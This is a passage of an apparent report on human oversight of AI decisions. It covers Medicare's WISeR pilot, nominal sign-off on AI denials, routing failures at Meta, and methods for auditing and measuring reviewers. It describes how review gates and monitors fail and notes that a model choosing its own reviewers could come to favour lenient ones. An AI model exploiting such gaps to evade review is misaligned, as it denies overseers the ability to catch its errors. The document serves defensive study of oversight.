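| All services, 2024 | 8% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9–98% |

Skilled nursing has by far the highest overturn rate of the three kinds of care, but insurers reversed a similar proportion of all denials for each (17%, 13% and 13%). The ranges are too wide and overlap too much for the figures to show where reviewers made the most mistakes.

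The overturn rate can even rank insurers in the wrong order. Suppose one insurer issues 100 denials, 20 of them wrong, and only those 20 patients appeal. Its overturn rate will be 100%. If a second insurer issues 100 denials, 60 of them wrong, and everyone appeals, its overturn rate will be only 60%, although it made three times as many mistakes.

A reversal on appeal doesn't always mean the first reviewer was wrong. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. Insurers may also concede for other reasons. In Medicare Advantage, if the insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. The other two markets KFF examined have no automatic outside review,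 and their overturn rates were lower, at 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the individual marketplaces, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage.

The inspector general found that one contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the skilled nursing requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. The inspector general questions whether contractors get enough training and oversight. Reviewers from the wrong field could also produce this pattern, as could strict criteria or missing records, and the reports don't separate these causes.

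An insurer that wanted to know its error rate could take a random sample of denials, appealed or not, and have specialists review them without seeing the first verdict. With 200 denials, it could estimate the rate to within about seven percentage points. It could do the same with approvals, which nobody has a reason to appeal. In a pipeline for AI output, overturned verdicts would be just as misleading a measure of error if reviewers or users challenged only a few of the verdicts.

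### The WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorization for very few services. In January 2026, CMS extended it to 13 more services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, through a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private companies run the reviews with the help of AI. Providers can skip the authorization request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

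CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to review a request and confirm that it doesn't meet Medicare's criteria before a company refuses it. If the provider then resubmits the request and asks for a peer-to-peer discussion, the company must supply a clinician with expertise in the patient's condition. A case is therefore only certain to reach a reviewer with that expertise after a denial, and only if the provider takes both steps.

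Approvals don't need a clinician's confirmation. The head of Humata Health, the contractor for Oklahoma, says in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of the cases where the clinical data support approval. Some providers no longer need approval. *July WISeR Updates* (2026), from Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington, announces a one-year exemption for providers with an approval rate of at least 80%. Up to a fifth of such a provider's past requests may not have been approved, and similar requests won't be reviewed in advance during the exemption.

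CMS argues that the pilot protects patients and taxpayers from care that is often wasteful. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the 13 services, rose almost 700% in two years, which led the inspector general to warn of fraud. CMS told KFF Health News that a "qualified human clinician" would review every request before any denial, and that it prohibits pay "tied to denial rates". Contractors are not paid for denials that patients overturn on appeal.

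Critics object mainly to the way CMS pays the contractors. CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* gives each contractor a share of "averted spending", the amount Medicare would have paid for the services it didn't cover. CMS adjusts that share for accuracy and speed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained about 1,000 pages of records by suing CMS and found that a poor quality score lowers the payment by only 5–10%. A contractor earns more when it refuses more, although CMS is right that it isn't paid for a high denial rate as such. Contractors lose payment when an appeal succeeds, but this is a limited safeguard if few people appeal. At the 18% appeal rate for skilled nursing, contractors would keep their payment for at least 82% of wrong denials, unless providers resubmitted the requests.

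The records also show delays. CMS expects an answer within three days, but one request was pending for 83. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, and CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. The *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office, which surveyed 16 hospitals, found that patients in Washington were waiting two to four times as long to complete the procedures. Contractors mostly blamed the rushed start, and Arizona's insisted that its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical review.

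According to EFF, two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. These figures don't show that the denials were wrong, because CMS chose these services on suspicion of overuse and many requests may have lacked documents. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish whether anyone lost necessary care. To find out, independent clinicians from the relevant specialties would need to check a sample of decisions, including approvals.

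The requirement for a clinician to confirm each denial doesn't cover approvals. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, warned CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. That plan would have eliminated review without breaking the rule.

The pilot's future is uncertain. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the document launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. A temporary spending law that expires on December 11 has kept the pilot running.

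### When a qualified person only signs

All these rules assume that the qualified person examines the case. In nominal review, that person signs a decision someone or something else has made, without really looking at it. The denial then has the right name and credentials on it, but the reviewer's knowledge played no part in the decision.

Doctors told Tahir about denials that didn't match their patients' files. A radiologist in Oklahoma had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the contractor refused the request because of numbness. A doctor in Arizona requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. The doctors suspect that the AI invented these details, while Humata's chief executive says he hasn't heard of any such errors. Whatever caused the errors, a clinician who had compared the refusal with the file should have noticed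 them. These few anecdotes can't show how often such errors happen.

Suppose software proposes 100 denials, 20 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes in the files they read leaves 4 wrong denials after reading every file, 12 after reading half, and 20 after reading none. The denials have the same signature in all three cases, so the signature doesn't show how many files the reviewer read.

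Since July 2026, the Arizona Legislature's *Denial of claims; review of claims* has required a medical director to individually review each medical-necessity denial before the insurer issues it. The director must form an independent medical judgement and can't base the denial only on a recommendation. The same duty applies to prior authorization. The rule covers any recommendation, including one from a nurse or contractor, so insurers can't avoid it by arguing about what counts as AI. Utah's new law uses almost the same language.

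Violations are hard to prove. A regulator could compare the number of denials with the hours that reviewers worked. At 15 minutes each, the 20,000 WISeR denials would have needed about ten full-time clinicians for three months, so a company with two could not have reviewed them properly. A low rate of disagreement with the software is weaker evidence, because the software may be usually right. Planting requests with recommendations known to be wrong would help distinguish accurate software from careless review, since a reviewer who reads the files should reject many of those recommendations.

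Disclosure can also help, because a surgeon who learns that a dermatologist denied a kyphoplasty request can raise the mismatch in an appeal. California insurers must give the provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. Iowa's law requires that the requesting provider receive a written statement of the reviewer's qualifications, and in Washington the patient also learns the reviewer's specialty.

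Arizona's rule also shows why an independent reviewer needs to be competent. The medical director must judge every kind of case but needs only a general licence. Suppose the software is right about 80% of the denials it proposes, while a specialist would judge 90% of them correctly and a director from another field 60%. If that director ignored the recommendations, more decisions would be wrong than if the director had approved them all. The law lets the director consider the recommendation as long as it isn't the only basis for the decision, so a sensible director would give it some weight or ask a specialist. But Arizona, unlike Montana, doesn't require the director to ask one.

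### The European requirement

The European Union's AI Act is broader. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. High-risk uses include deciding on a public authority's behalf whether someone is eligible for healthcare services, so the Act would probably cover a European version of WISeR.

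The duty applies to oversight of the whole system, so it covers favourable decisions, which most of the American laws leave to software, as well as refusals. But it defines competence even less specifically than California's standard does. It doesn't mention specialties or the particular case, and an organisation could plausibly argue that a general training course was enough.

The duty was due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, including those used in decisions about eligibility for healthcare, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

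## How automated routing fails and how failures are found

In a pipeline that handles thousands of outputs a day, software usually has to decide where each one goes. If it mistakenly releases an output without review, even a qualified and careful reviewer has no chance to judge it. Routing mistakes can be harder to notice than a reviewer's, because a reviewer's verdict has a name on it and someone can ask that person about it later, while an output released without review may leave nothing to follow up.

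### Four failures

A router can release an output that needed review, or send it to someone from the wrong field. It can also lack a suitable category. If the only choices are medication, imaging and surgery, a recommendation whose weak point is statistical will go to a medication reviewer even when the software works perfectly. The router can also be unable to detect the same kind of flaw as the model under review, in which case it won't choose a reviewer for their ability to find it.

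| Failure | In the dosing example | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Never sent | The recommendation goes straight to the ward | A release that looks like any other |
| Wrong field | A radiologist receives it | A transfer or complaint, if the radiologist speaks up |
| No category | A pharmacist receives it because there is no category for statistical arguments | Nothing unusual, because "medication" is a correct label |
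| Shared blind spot | The router, like the model, misses the flaw in the patient data and treats the case as routine | Nothing unusual, even if a similar model rechecks the decision |

A blind spot shared by the router and the model can cause the other failures, usually by keeping outputs from being sent to reviewers. It needs separate attention because it affects faulty outputs most. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty and people have time to review 300. A random selection would include about 30 of the faulty outputs, and a good router's selection might include 80. A router that misses the model's typical mistakes might select only 10, which is worse than choosing at random.

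### One model, eight configurations

A router's choices can also depend on settings that seem unimportant. In *Beyond accuracy*, Louise Yorke used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assign one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that members of parliament had asked British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008. Yorke compared the model's labels with those of human coders from a research project.

Yorke tested eight configurations that an organisation might reasonably choose. The default gave the model a description of each topic, a coding rule and six examples. Others left out the examples, added the historical period or the speaker's party, or asked the model to reason before it answered.

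The configurations matched the human coding about equally often, between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But they were not right and wrong about the same questions. The published figures imply this breakdown of the 1,199 questions that received a label from every configuration:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| All eight matched the human coding | 717 |
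| Some matched and some didn't | 215 |
| None matched, and all eight gave the same label | 191 |
| None matched, and their labels differed | 76 |

The label for 291 questions (24.3%) depended on the configuration. Some of this variation is random. When Yorke ran the default five times, pairs of runs differed on an average of 2.78% of labels. The other configurations differed from the default on 5.0% to 11.6%. However, the repeat runs came about five months after the main experiment, and the model may have changed in between.

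Yorke also tried a rule for deciding which outputs a person should check. It flagged an output if the highest probability the model assigned to any topic, at a chosen point in its answer, was below 0.99. With the default configuration, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs, and 83.6% of the rest matched the human coding. When the model reasoned step by step first, it flagged only 0.9%, and 68.7% of the rest matched. Across all eight configurations, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

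These figures imply that, under the default, about 10% of all outputs would have been wrong according to the human coding and would not have been reviewed. With step-by-step reasoning, the share would have been 31%.

Part of the difference may be a measurement problem. When the model reasons first, the procedure may take the probability from a point before the final answer, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. A measurement problem would be just as damaging to a working pipeline, though, because an engineer who added reasoning to improve the labels could cut human reviews by a factor of 40 without changing the review rule.

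The review in this experiment was hypothetical. Nobody checked the flagged outputs, so the results can't show how many errors people would have corrected.

### If the topic chose the reviewer

Yorke tested whether AI labels could distort the picture of what Parliament discusses. Many routers would do much the same sorting, so although the experiment did not involve choosing reviewers, we can infer what would have happened if each label had decided who reviewed the question.

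About 30% of the questions would have gone to a different field from the one the human coders chose. For 24%, the field would have depended on the configuration. Neither figure is an estimate of misrouting in ordinary use, because the sample included far more questions on rare topics than Parliament normally asks, the human coders may have made mistakes, and someone from a neighbouring field may judge a question just as well.

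Misrouting would have affected some fields much more than others. The human coders had assigned 60 of the questions to Public Lands, but the configurations gave that label to only 5 of them on average. They sent about 23 to International Affairs and 16 to Government Operations. A specialist in public lands would have missed nearly all the relevant questions and had no way of knowing. Reviewers in the other two fields could have noticed, but they would have seen only a few odd questions among many of their own.

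Staffing would also have been hard to plan, because the share of questions assigned to International Affairs varied with the configuration. After Yorke adjusted the sample to reflect the normal mix of topics, that share ranged from 12.6% to 16.0%.

Some questions didn't fit a single topic. In a 2006 question about domestic violence, an MP asked for support for victims and mentioned women who could become homeless and a local refuge that was short of money. The human coders and five configurations chose Law and Crime, while three configurations chose Social Welfare. Both labels are reasonable, but a reviewer who knew only criminal law might have overlooked the refuge's funding. A more accurate model wouldn't solve this problem if it still had to pick one topic.

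### Arabic-language moderation at Meta

An overly broad category may have caused mistakes on a much larger scale at Meta. Its moderators judge Facebook and Instagram posts rather than AI outputs, but Meta also has to send each post to someone who can understand it.

During the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021, civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech. Meta later commissioned an independent review from BSR, a consultancy that works on human rights in business. In September 2022, BSR reported that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. BSR listed two possible causes for Meta to investigate: the software that detected violations may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and posts may not have reached moderators who understood the dialect.

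BSR did not establish that misrouting had happened or estimate how many posts it affected. Meta also had too few Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking moderators for a caseload that rose as much as tenfold on peak days, so moderators would have struggled to keep up even with perfect routing.

Later interviews make the explanation more plausible. For *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) interviewed six current and former moderators who worked for contractors in North Africa. Moderators for both Meta and TikTok said they had received posts from any Arab country, whatever their own dialect. A dialect mismatch can matter even for everyday words, since *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. One moderator blamed most mistakes on people not understanding the language, although six interviews can't show how common such mistakes were.

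If this is what happened in 2021, the router worked as designed, and the routing records would have shown no error. It matched Arabic posts with Arabic speakers, but more than 400 million people in 22 countries speak Arabic, and their dialects differ widely. Hebrew moderators, by contrast, were likely to know both the language and the local context, because most Hebrew speakers live in Israel.

Appeals revealed some of the wrongful removals, but users who didn't appeal kept the penalties on their accounts. Meta had no measure of how often it failed to remove posts that broke its rules.

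The software and the moderators in this case may also have been prone to the same mistakes. Meta trained its detection software on moderators' past decisions, and BSR thought the software had probably learned their mistakes. An innocent phrase in an unfamiliar dialect could then mislead both the software that flagged the post and the person who checked it.

One of the 21 recommendations in BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* was to route Arabic posts by dialect and region. Meta (2022) said only that it was assessing whether this was feasible. Meta (2023) reported that a review of two years of data had found that dialect routing would make moderation of the most serious content more precise but would require a "fundamental change" to Meta's systems. Meta (2024) listed the work as still in progress.

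In November 2024, Meta launched a system that detects a post's dialect and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it. Meta has marked the recommendation as complete and expects fewer errors (Meta, 2025), but it gives no error rates from before or after the launch, so outsiders can't tell how much the new routing helped.

Fewer posts now reach a moderator. Meta (2026) announced in March that AI would take over more moderation, while people would keep the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June.

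Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees complained in November that the AI systems handled nuance badly, particularly in languages other than English. Meta responded that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average. Both could be right, because the average can improve while results in one dialect get worse.

### Auditing a random sample

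The most general way to find routing failures is to pick outputs at random and work out who should have reviewed each one. The sample has to include outputs that nobody reviewed, since some of them may have needed review.

The second reviewer must be chosen independently of the router. If the auditor relies on the router's label, the dosing recommendation will go to another pharmacist, who will probably approve it again. A better method is for someone who hasn't seen the label or the first verdict to read the output, write down what expertise it needs, and find a reviewer who has it. Comparing the two verdicts is not enough to identify misrouting, because well-matched reviewers sometimes disagree and badly matched ones sometimes agree.

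Suppose the router misroutes 2% of outputs. As with the hidden errors in the section on medical referral, the organisation needs to check about 150 outputs for a 95% chance of finding one. The exact number comes from the chance that all n audited outputs were routed correctly, which is 0.98ⁿ:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

If 2% of outputs are misrouted, auditors have to check a random sample of 149 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That number is practically the same whether the pipeline handles ten thousand outputs or ten million. If auditors recognise only 70% of the misrouted outputs they see, it rises to 213. Auditors can learn little from one case about how common the problem is. Measuring a rate of about 2% to within one percentage point takes around 750 outputs.

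A smaller sample can be enough if the failures are concentrated in one field, as they were with Public Lands. Suppose a field produces 4% of all outputs and the router misroutes half of them, so 2% of all outputs are misrouted. Auditing five outputs from that field would give a 97% chance of finding at least one misrouted output. But the field's outputs are hard to identify, because the router has filed the misrouted ones under other fields. A hospital could instead sample by the ward that requested each output, and a social media company by the country each post came from.

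### Planted errors, complaints and new versions

Random samples may contain few or no examples of a rare but dangerous error, so an organisation can plant outputs with known errors to test whether its review process catches them. If it inserts them before the router, it can tell routing failures from reviewing failures. For example, it can check whether a recommendation with a planted statistical flaw never reached a statistician or reached one who approved it.

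If 45 of 50 planted outputs reach the right field, the router's true success rate for that kind of flaw is probably between 78% and 97%. The result applies only to flaws that someone thought to include. People from several fields should write the planted errors, because a model is unlikely to produce good examples of a flaw it can't recognise. The organisation also has to remove every planted output before anyone acts on it.

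Reviewers can report that an output doesn't suit their expertise, for instance with the "not my field" response described earlier. These reports are quick and easy to make, but they can't reveal outputs that no reviewer received, and reviewers need a reason to make them. The moderators Elswah studied worked under a strict system that measured their speed and accuracy, and one at TikTok had between 20 seconds and a minute to judge each video. Another moderator described the attitude to dialects as "just carry on with keeping a blind eye on it."

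An audit can show how many cases the reports miss. If it finds 20 outputs that went to the wrong field, and reviewers had reported only 5 of them, the true total is probably about four times the number reported.

Before replacing a router, an organisation can run the old and new versions on the same outputs and have people examine the outputs that the two versions send to different fields. Running the old version twice beforehand shows how much of the difference is random. If the pipeline already randomises some assignments, the organisation can also use off-policy estimates to compare how accurate verdicts would be under each version.

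Disagreement between configurations is a useful warning sign. In Yorke's experiment, the default configuration differed from the human coding on about 60% of the questions where the configurations disagreed, compared with 21% where they agreed. But checking only the disputed questions would have missed more than half of the default's apparent errors (191 of about 365).

Leaving disputed outputs out of a test makes a router look better than it is. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the default's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, though no labels had changed. This filter also removed half of the Public Lands questions, on which the model did badly.

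An even simpler check is to count how many outputs go to each field, and how many go to no reviewer, after every change to the router. If the share sent for review fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, the drop would be obvious within a day.

### Who should control the router

If the reviewed model chooses its own reviewers and has missed a flaw in its answer, it is also likely to miss the need for someone who could find that flaw, even though it can often list the fields the answer draws on. If developers train the model on the resulting verdicts, they may also unintentionally reward it for choosing reviewers who approve more.

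The model's suggestions can still be useful if it can add reviewers but not remove them. Utah's prescription pilot works partly this way. The AI system can refer a renewal to a physician, but the agreement with the state sets the minimum share of renewals that physicians review.

Using a different model as the router should reduce shared errors, but it is hard to know by how much. Yorke's eight configurations all used GPT-4o, so their agreement is not independent evidence that a label is right. The original experiment had 17 configurations, including one with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, but the labels and scores survive only for those eight. Using a different kind of system does not guarantee independence either. If Meta's detection software did learn its moderators' mistakes, it is an example of this.

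An organisation can measure how much misrouting overlaps with faulty outputs by comparing the misrouting rates for faulty and correct outputs in its audit. Suppose a tenth of outputs are faulty, and the router misroutes 15% of those but only 2% of the correct ones. The overall misrouting rate of 3.3% looks tolerable, but the router is 7.5 times as likely to misroute a faulty output as a correct one.

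Another option is to use two routers and review everything that either one selects. Two routers that each miss 20% of the outputs that need review will together miss 4% if their errors are unrelated, but still 20% if they miss the same outputs. One router could be a fixed rule, such as sending every recommendation based on patient records to a statistician. This would waste some of the statistician's time, but the rule is easy to inspect and doesn't depend on a model detecting the flaw.

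Organisations also need to control who can change the router's settings. In May 2021, someone working in Meta's outsourced services added terms from a US Treasury list to a list of blocked hashtags. The Treasury list included the Al Aqsa Brigade, so Meta hid #AlAqsa from search results, although many people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. BSR blamed a lack of oversight, and Meta now requires internal specialists to approve such additions. An organisation could require similar approval for changes to a router's categories or thresholds, preferably by someone who isn't under pressure to release outputs quickly. The same person or team could draw the audit sample, so that the router doesn't affect which of its decisions people check.

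Official rules leave most of this to the organisations. Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services and found that both sets call for testing and human oversight. One British framework recommends testing what triggers a handover to a person. But the documents leave many measures and thresholds unspecified, and they don't consistently call for organisations to report how their configuration affects which outputs people review. Yorke proposes a short record for each system that includes the model version, the review rule, the person responsible for the assessment and what would trigger further action. Organisations could easily add the share of outputs that each version of the router sends to each field.

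## Questions that no single expert can judge

Even a perfect router can't find a good reviewer for an output that depends on several fields when nobody knows them all. It could send the dosing recommendation to both a pharmacist and a statistician, but the recommendation can be wrong even if both reviewers are right. Suppose the pharmacist confirms that guidelines permit the reduced dose, and the statistician confirms that it prevented bleeding among the patients in the records. If those patients were mostly in their sixties with slightly weak kidneys, and this patient is 90 and close to kidney failure, the evidence may not apply. Neither reviewer was asked to compare this patient with the ones in the records, so both could miss the problem without making a mistake.

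AI systems may be especially prone to errors where parts of an argument join. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a system that spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and reading papers, then writes reports on what it found. Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Kind of statement | Checked | Wrong | Accuracy |
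|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 8 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 5 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 8 | 57.9% |

If specialists had caught every error in the first two rows, 8 of the 21 errors would have remained. The sample is small, so the true accuracy of the interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Scientists can also disagree more easily about an interpretation than about a calculation.

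### Panels, sequential review and separate verdicts

Specialists on a panel can talk to each other, but they might notice that the records don't match the patient only if the pharmacist mentions the patient's age and the statistician mentions the ages in the records. Groups are bad at bringing out facts that only one member knows. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different fact that points to innocence. Each person votes guilty because they know two facts that suggest guilt and only one that suggests innocence, although together they know three that suggest innocence and two that suggest guilt.

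When the facts needed for the best decision are split among group members, psychologists call the situation a hidden profile. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites an analysis of 65 studies in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when every member had all the facts. One common explanation, according to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, is that people mention and repeat shared facts more often than unshared ones. Because researchers design these tasks so that the shared facts favor a worse choice, ordinary panels probably do better.

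Voting can create another problem. In *Group knowledge and group rationality*, Christian List imagines three experts reporting on air pollution in a city:

| | Pollution is above a certain level | Pollution above that level causes disease | Residents are at greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

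Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. The panel would therefore approve the argument if it voted on the premises, but reject it if it voted on the conclusion. List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that any voting rule that allows all consistent opinions, counts everyone equally and treats every statement alike will sometimes give a contradictory or incomplete result.

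A pipeline can avoid the contradiction with what List calls a distributed premise-based procedure, in which specialists judge only the premises in their own field and the group derives the conclusion from their verdicts. Two pharmacists would then be unable to outvote the statistician on the statistics. Giving reviewers of unequal ability an equal say can make decisions worse. In experiments described in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, deciding together helped pairs of people with similar ability but hurt pairs with unequal ability.

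When experts give separate verdicts on parts of an AI's output, the result depends heavily on who divides it up. Suppose an AI recommends a dose, and reviewers check only that the dose is permitted and that it worked for the patients in the records. Both premises can pass without anyone considering whether those patients are similar enough to this one. The solution is to list that similarity as a separate premise and give it to someone who can see both the patient's file and the analysis. This works only for connecting assumptions that someone thinks to list.

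In sequential review, each specialist sees the previous one's notes. The last reviewer is in the best position to check how the parts fit together, but may not understand the earlier parts well enough to do so. If the pharmacist's note contains only "dose approved", the statistician has no reason to ask about the patient's age. A reviewer who finds a mismatch also needs to be able to send the output back, since the pharmacist approved the dose before anyone had examined the records.

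Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" that could expose such gaps in AI development. They accept that no single person can answer for every part of a large piece of AI-assisted research, but they want the team to be able to do so collectively. At the audit meeting, the people responsible explain the work to independent auditors without help from AI, much as in a thesis defence. If they fail, development of that work stops until they fix the problem. Reviewers of a cross-field output could be questioned in the same way, including about who checked each point where the fields meet.

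### Asking one random specialist

Sometimes a question belongs to one field, but nobody knows which. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose a way to measure an AI system's accuracy on such questions. They assume that each question has K possible answers and that each answer falls in a different specialist's field. For example, a patient's illness might be a disease of the heart, lungs, nerves or blood, so K is 4. For each question, the organisation takes three steps:

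1. It picks one of the four specialists at random.
2. It asks whether the answer is the one in that specialist's field.
3. It records a "yes" as an ordinary label, which gives the correct answer, and a "no" as a complementary label, which rules out one answer without identifying the correct one.

A cardiologist may be able to tell that an illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. A judgment like this, which only rules out an answer, is called a complementary label. Picking the specialist at random usually wastes expertise, but here it makes the label equally likely to rule out any of the wrong answers, which the accuracy estimate depends on.

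Let A be the model's accuracy, and let q be the share of complementary labels that it avoids, meaning that it doesn't choose the answer the specialist ruled out. When the model is right, it always avoids the label. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that the specialist ruled out that particular one is 1/(K − 1). Therefore

q = A + (1 − A) × (1 − 1/(K − 1)) = (A + K − 2) ÷ (K − 1)

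Solving for A gives the estimate:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If there are four options and the model avoids 90% of the labels, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The correction is large because a complementary label is easy to avoid. A model that guesses at random avoids 75% of the labels, and one that is always wrong still avoids 67%.

The formula also multiplies any chance error in q by K − 1, so the estimate needs more labels. To be as precise as an estimate from ordinary labels, it needs this many times as many:

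1 + (K − 2)/A

With four options and an accuracy of 80%, it takes 3.5 times as many complementary labels as ordinary ones to estimate accuracy with the same precision. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 71 times as many, so 7,100 complementary labels would give only as much precision as 100 ordinary ones. The three steps also produce some ordinary labels, about one for every K questions, where K is the number of options. Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the two kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise one.

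### Results with generated labels

Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets and generated all the labels from the known answers. No specialists took part, so the results show how well the method works when every label is correct. The table gives estimates averaged over three runs, each with 300 ordinary labels (120 for GPQA). The estimates in the third column are based on the same number of complementary labels, and those in the last column are based on the ordinary labels plus K − 1 times as many complementary ones.

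| Test | Accuracy on the full dataset | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 78.3% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 92.7% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 59.5% | 64.2% | 59.2% | 65.1% |
| Mathematics | 44.2% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 44.9% |
| Mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning | 83.9% | 84.9% | 80.4% | 83.9% |

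The complementary labels look better in this table than they were. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options, estimates from individual runs using complementary labels had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for ordinary labels. Estimates that combined both kinds of label were off by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for ordinary labels alone, but they also used far more labels.

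Complementary labels can give much less precise estimates when there are many options, as the finance test shows. The model had to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, and its accuracy was only around 20%. Even with 15 complementary labels for every ordinary one, the complementary estimate had a standard error of 16.5 points, compared with 7.1 for the ordinary estimate. Combining the two estimates reduced the standard error to 6.5 points. On a test of sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, the accuracy estimates were much closer, at 70.4% from ordinary labels, 68.8% from complementary labels and 69.7% from both.

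Complementary labels can also guide improvements to an AI system. Yin and colleagues used them to score designs in ADAS and AFlow, two programs that automatically search for better ways to combine several language model calls. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on advanced science, mathematics and medical abstracts.

The researchers tried both q and the corrected accuracy as the score. On GPQA, the system ADAS found using q was right 47.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the one found using corrected accuracy. The researchers attribute such differences to the correction amplifying noise. But the two scores always rank designs in the same order, so much of the difference may come from chance variation between searches.

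### When the specialists make mistakes

Real specialists will sometimes fail to recognise a case from their own field. Yin and colleagues didn't test how much this matters, but we can easily calculate it with their formula. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with four options each, the model answers 80% correctly, and the relevant specialist wrongly answers "no" 20% of the time.

The right specialist receives about 250 of the questions and wrongly answers "no" to 50 of them. The other specialists correctly answer "no" to the remaining 750, so there are 800 complementary labels. The model avoids 700 of the 750 correct labels. A wrong label rules out the correct answer, so the model avoids it only when its own answer is wrong, which happens on about 10 of the 50. In total, the model avoids 710 of the 800 labels, or 88.75%, and the formula gives an accuracy of about 66% instead of 80%.

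Only one in sixteen of those labels was wrong, and people make mistakes at similar rates. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, showed online workers images with four possible labels and asked them to pick one that did not apply. Depending on the dataset, between 2.8% and 5.2% of their choices were actually the correct label, and the rate was 3.9% on a dataset with ten categories. If Yin and colleagues' method had that error rate with ten options, a model that was 80% accurate would appear to be about 52% accurate.

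The workers also chose some labels, such as "airplane" and "automobile", more often than others. Yin and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing at random which answer to ask about. Models trained on the workers' labels did much worse than models trained on generated ones. With one standard algorithm, accuracy fell from 64% to 35%. Wang and colleagues found that wrong labels were the main cause.

The method is more reliable for comparing models than for deciding whether one is good enough. In the four-option example, a model that is 70% accurate would appear to be 59% accurate, so it would still rank below the better model. This assumes that the specialists' mistakes are unrelated to either model's. An organisation could use test items to measure how often specialists wrongly say "no" and correct the estimate.

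### Choosing the specialist on purpose

An organisation that already has the model's answers may not need randomly chosen specialists. If the model answers that a patient has a heart disease, a cardiologist can judge whether that is right. One verdict per question then gives as much information about the model's accuracy as an ordinary label. But labels from randomly chosen specialists don't depend on the model's answers, so the organisation can reuse them to test the next model.

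Another way to get reusable labels is to ask the specialists in turn until one says "yes" or only one answer remains. With four options, this takes an average of 2.25 verdicts per question, while the random method needs about 2.2 for the same precision if the model is 80% accurate, counting both kinds of label. With 16 options and a model that is 20% accurate, asking in turn takes 8.4 verdicts and the random method takes about 13. The random method is therefore most useful when the organisation can't get several specialists to look at the same case.

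None of these methods works if the answer falls between fields. Yin and colleagues suggest using their method to trace a software bug by asking engineers whether it comes from their component. If the bug comes from the way two components interact, every engineer can truthfully answer "no". With four components, the formula would put the model's accuracy on such bugs at 25%, even though every available answer is wrong. Adding "an interaction between components" as an option would help if someone is qualified to judge it.

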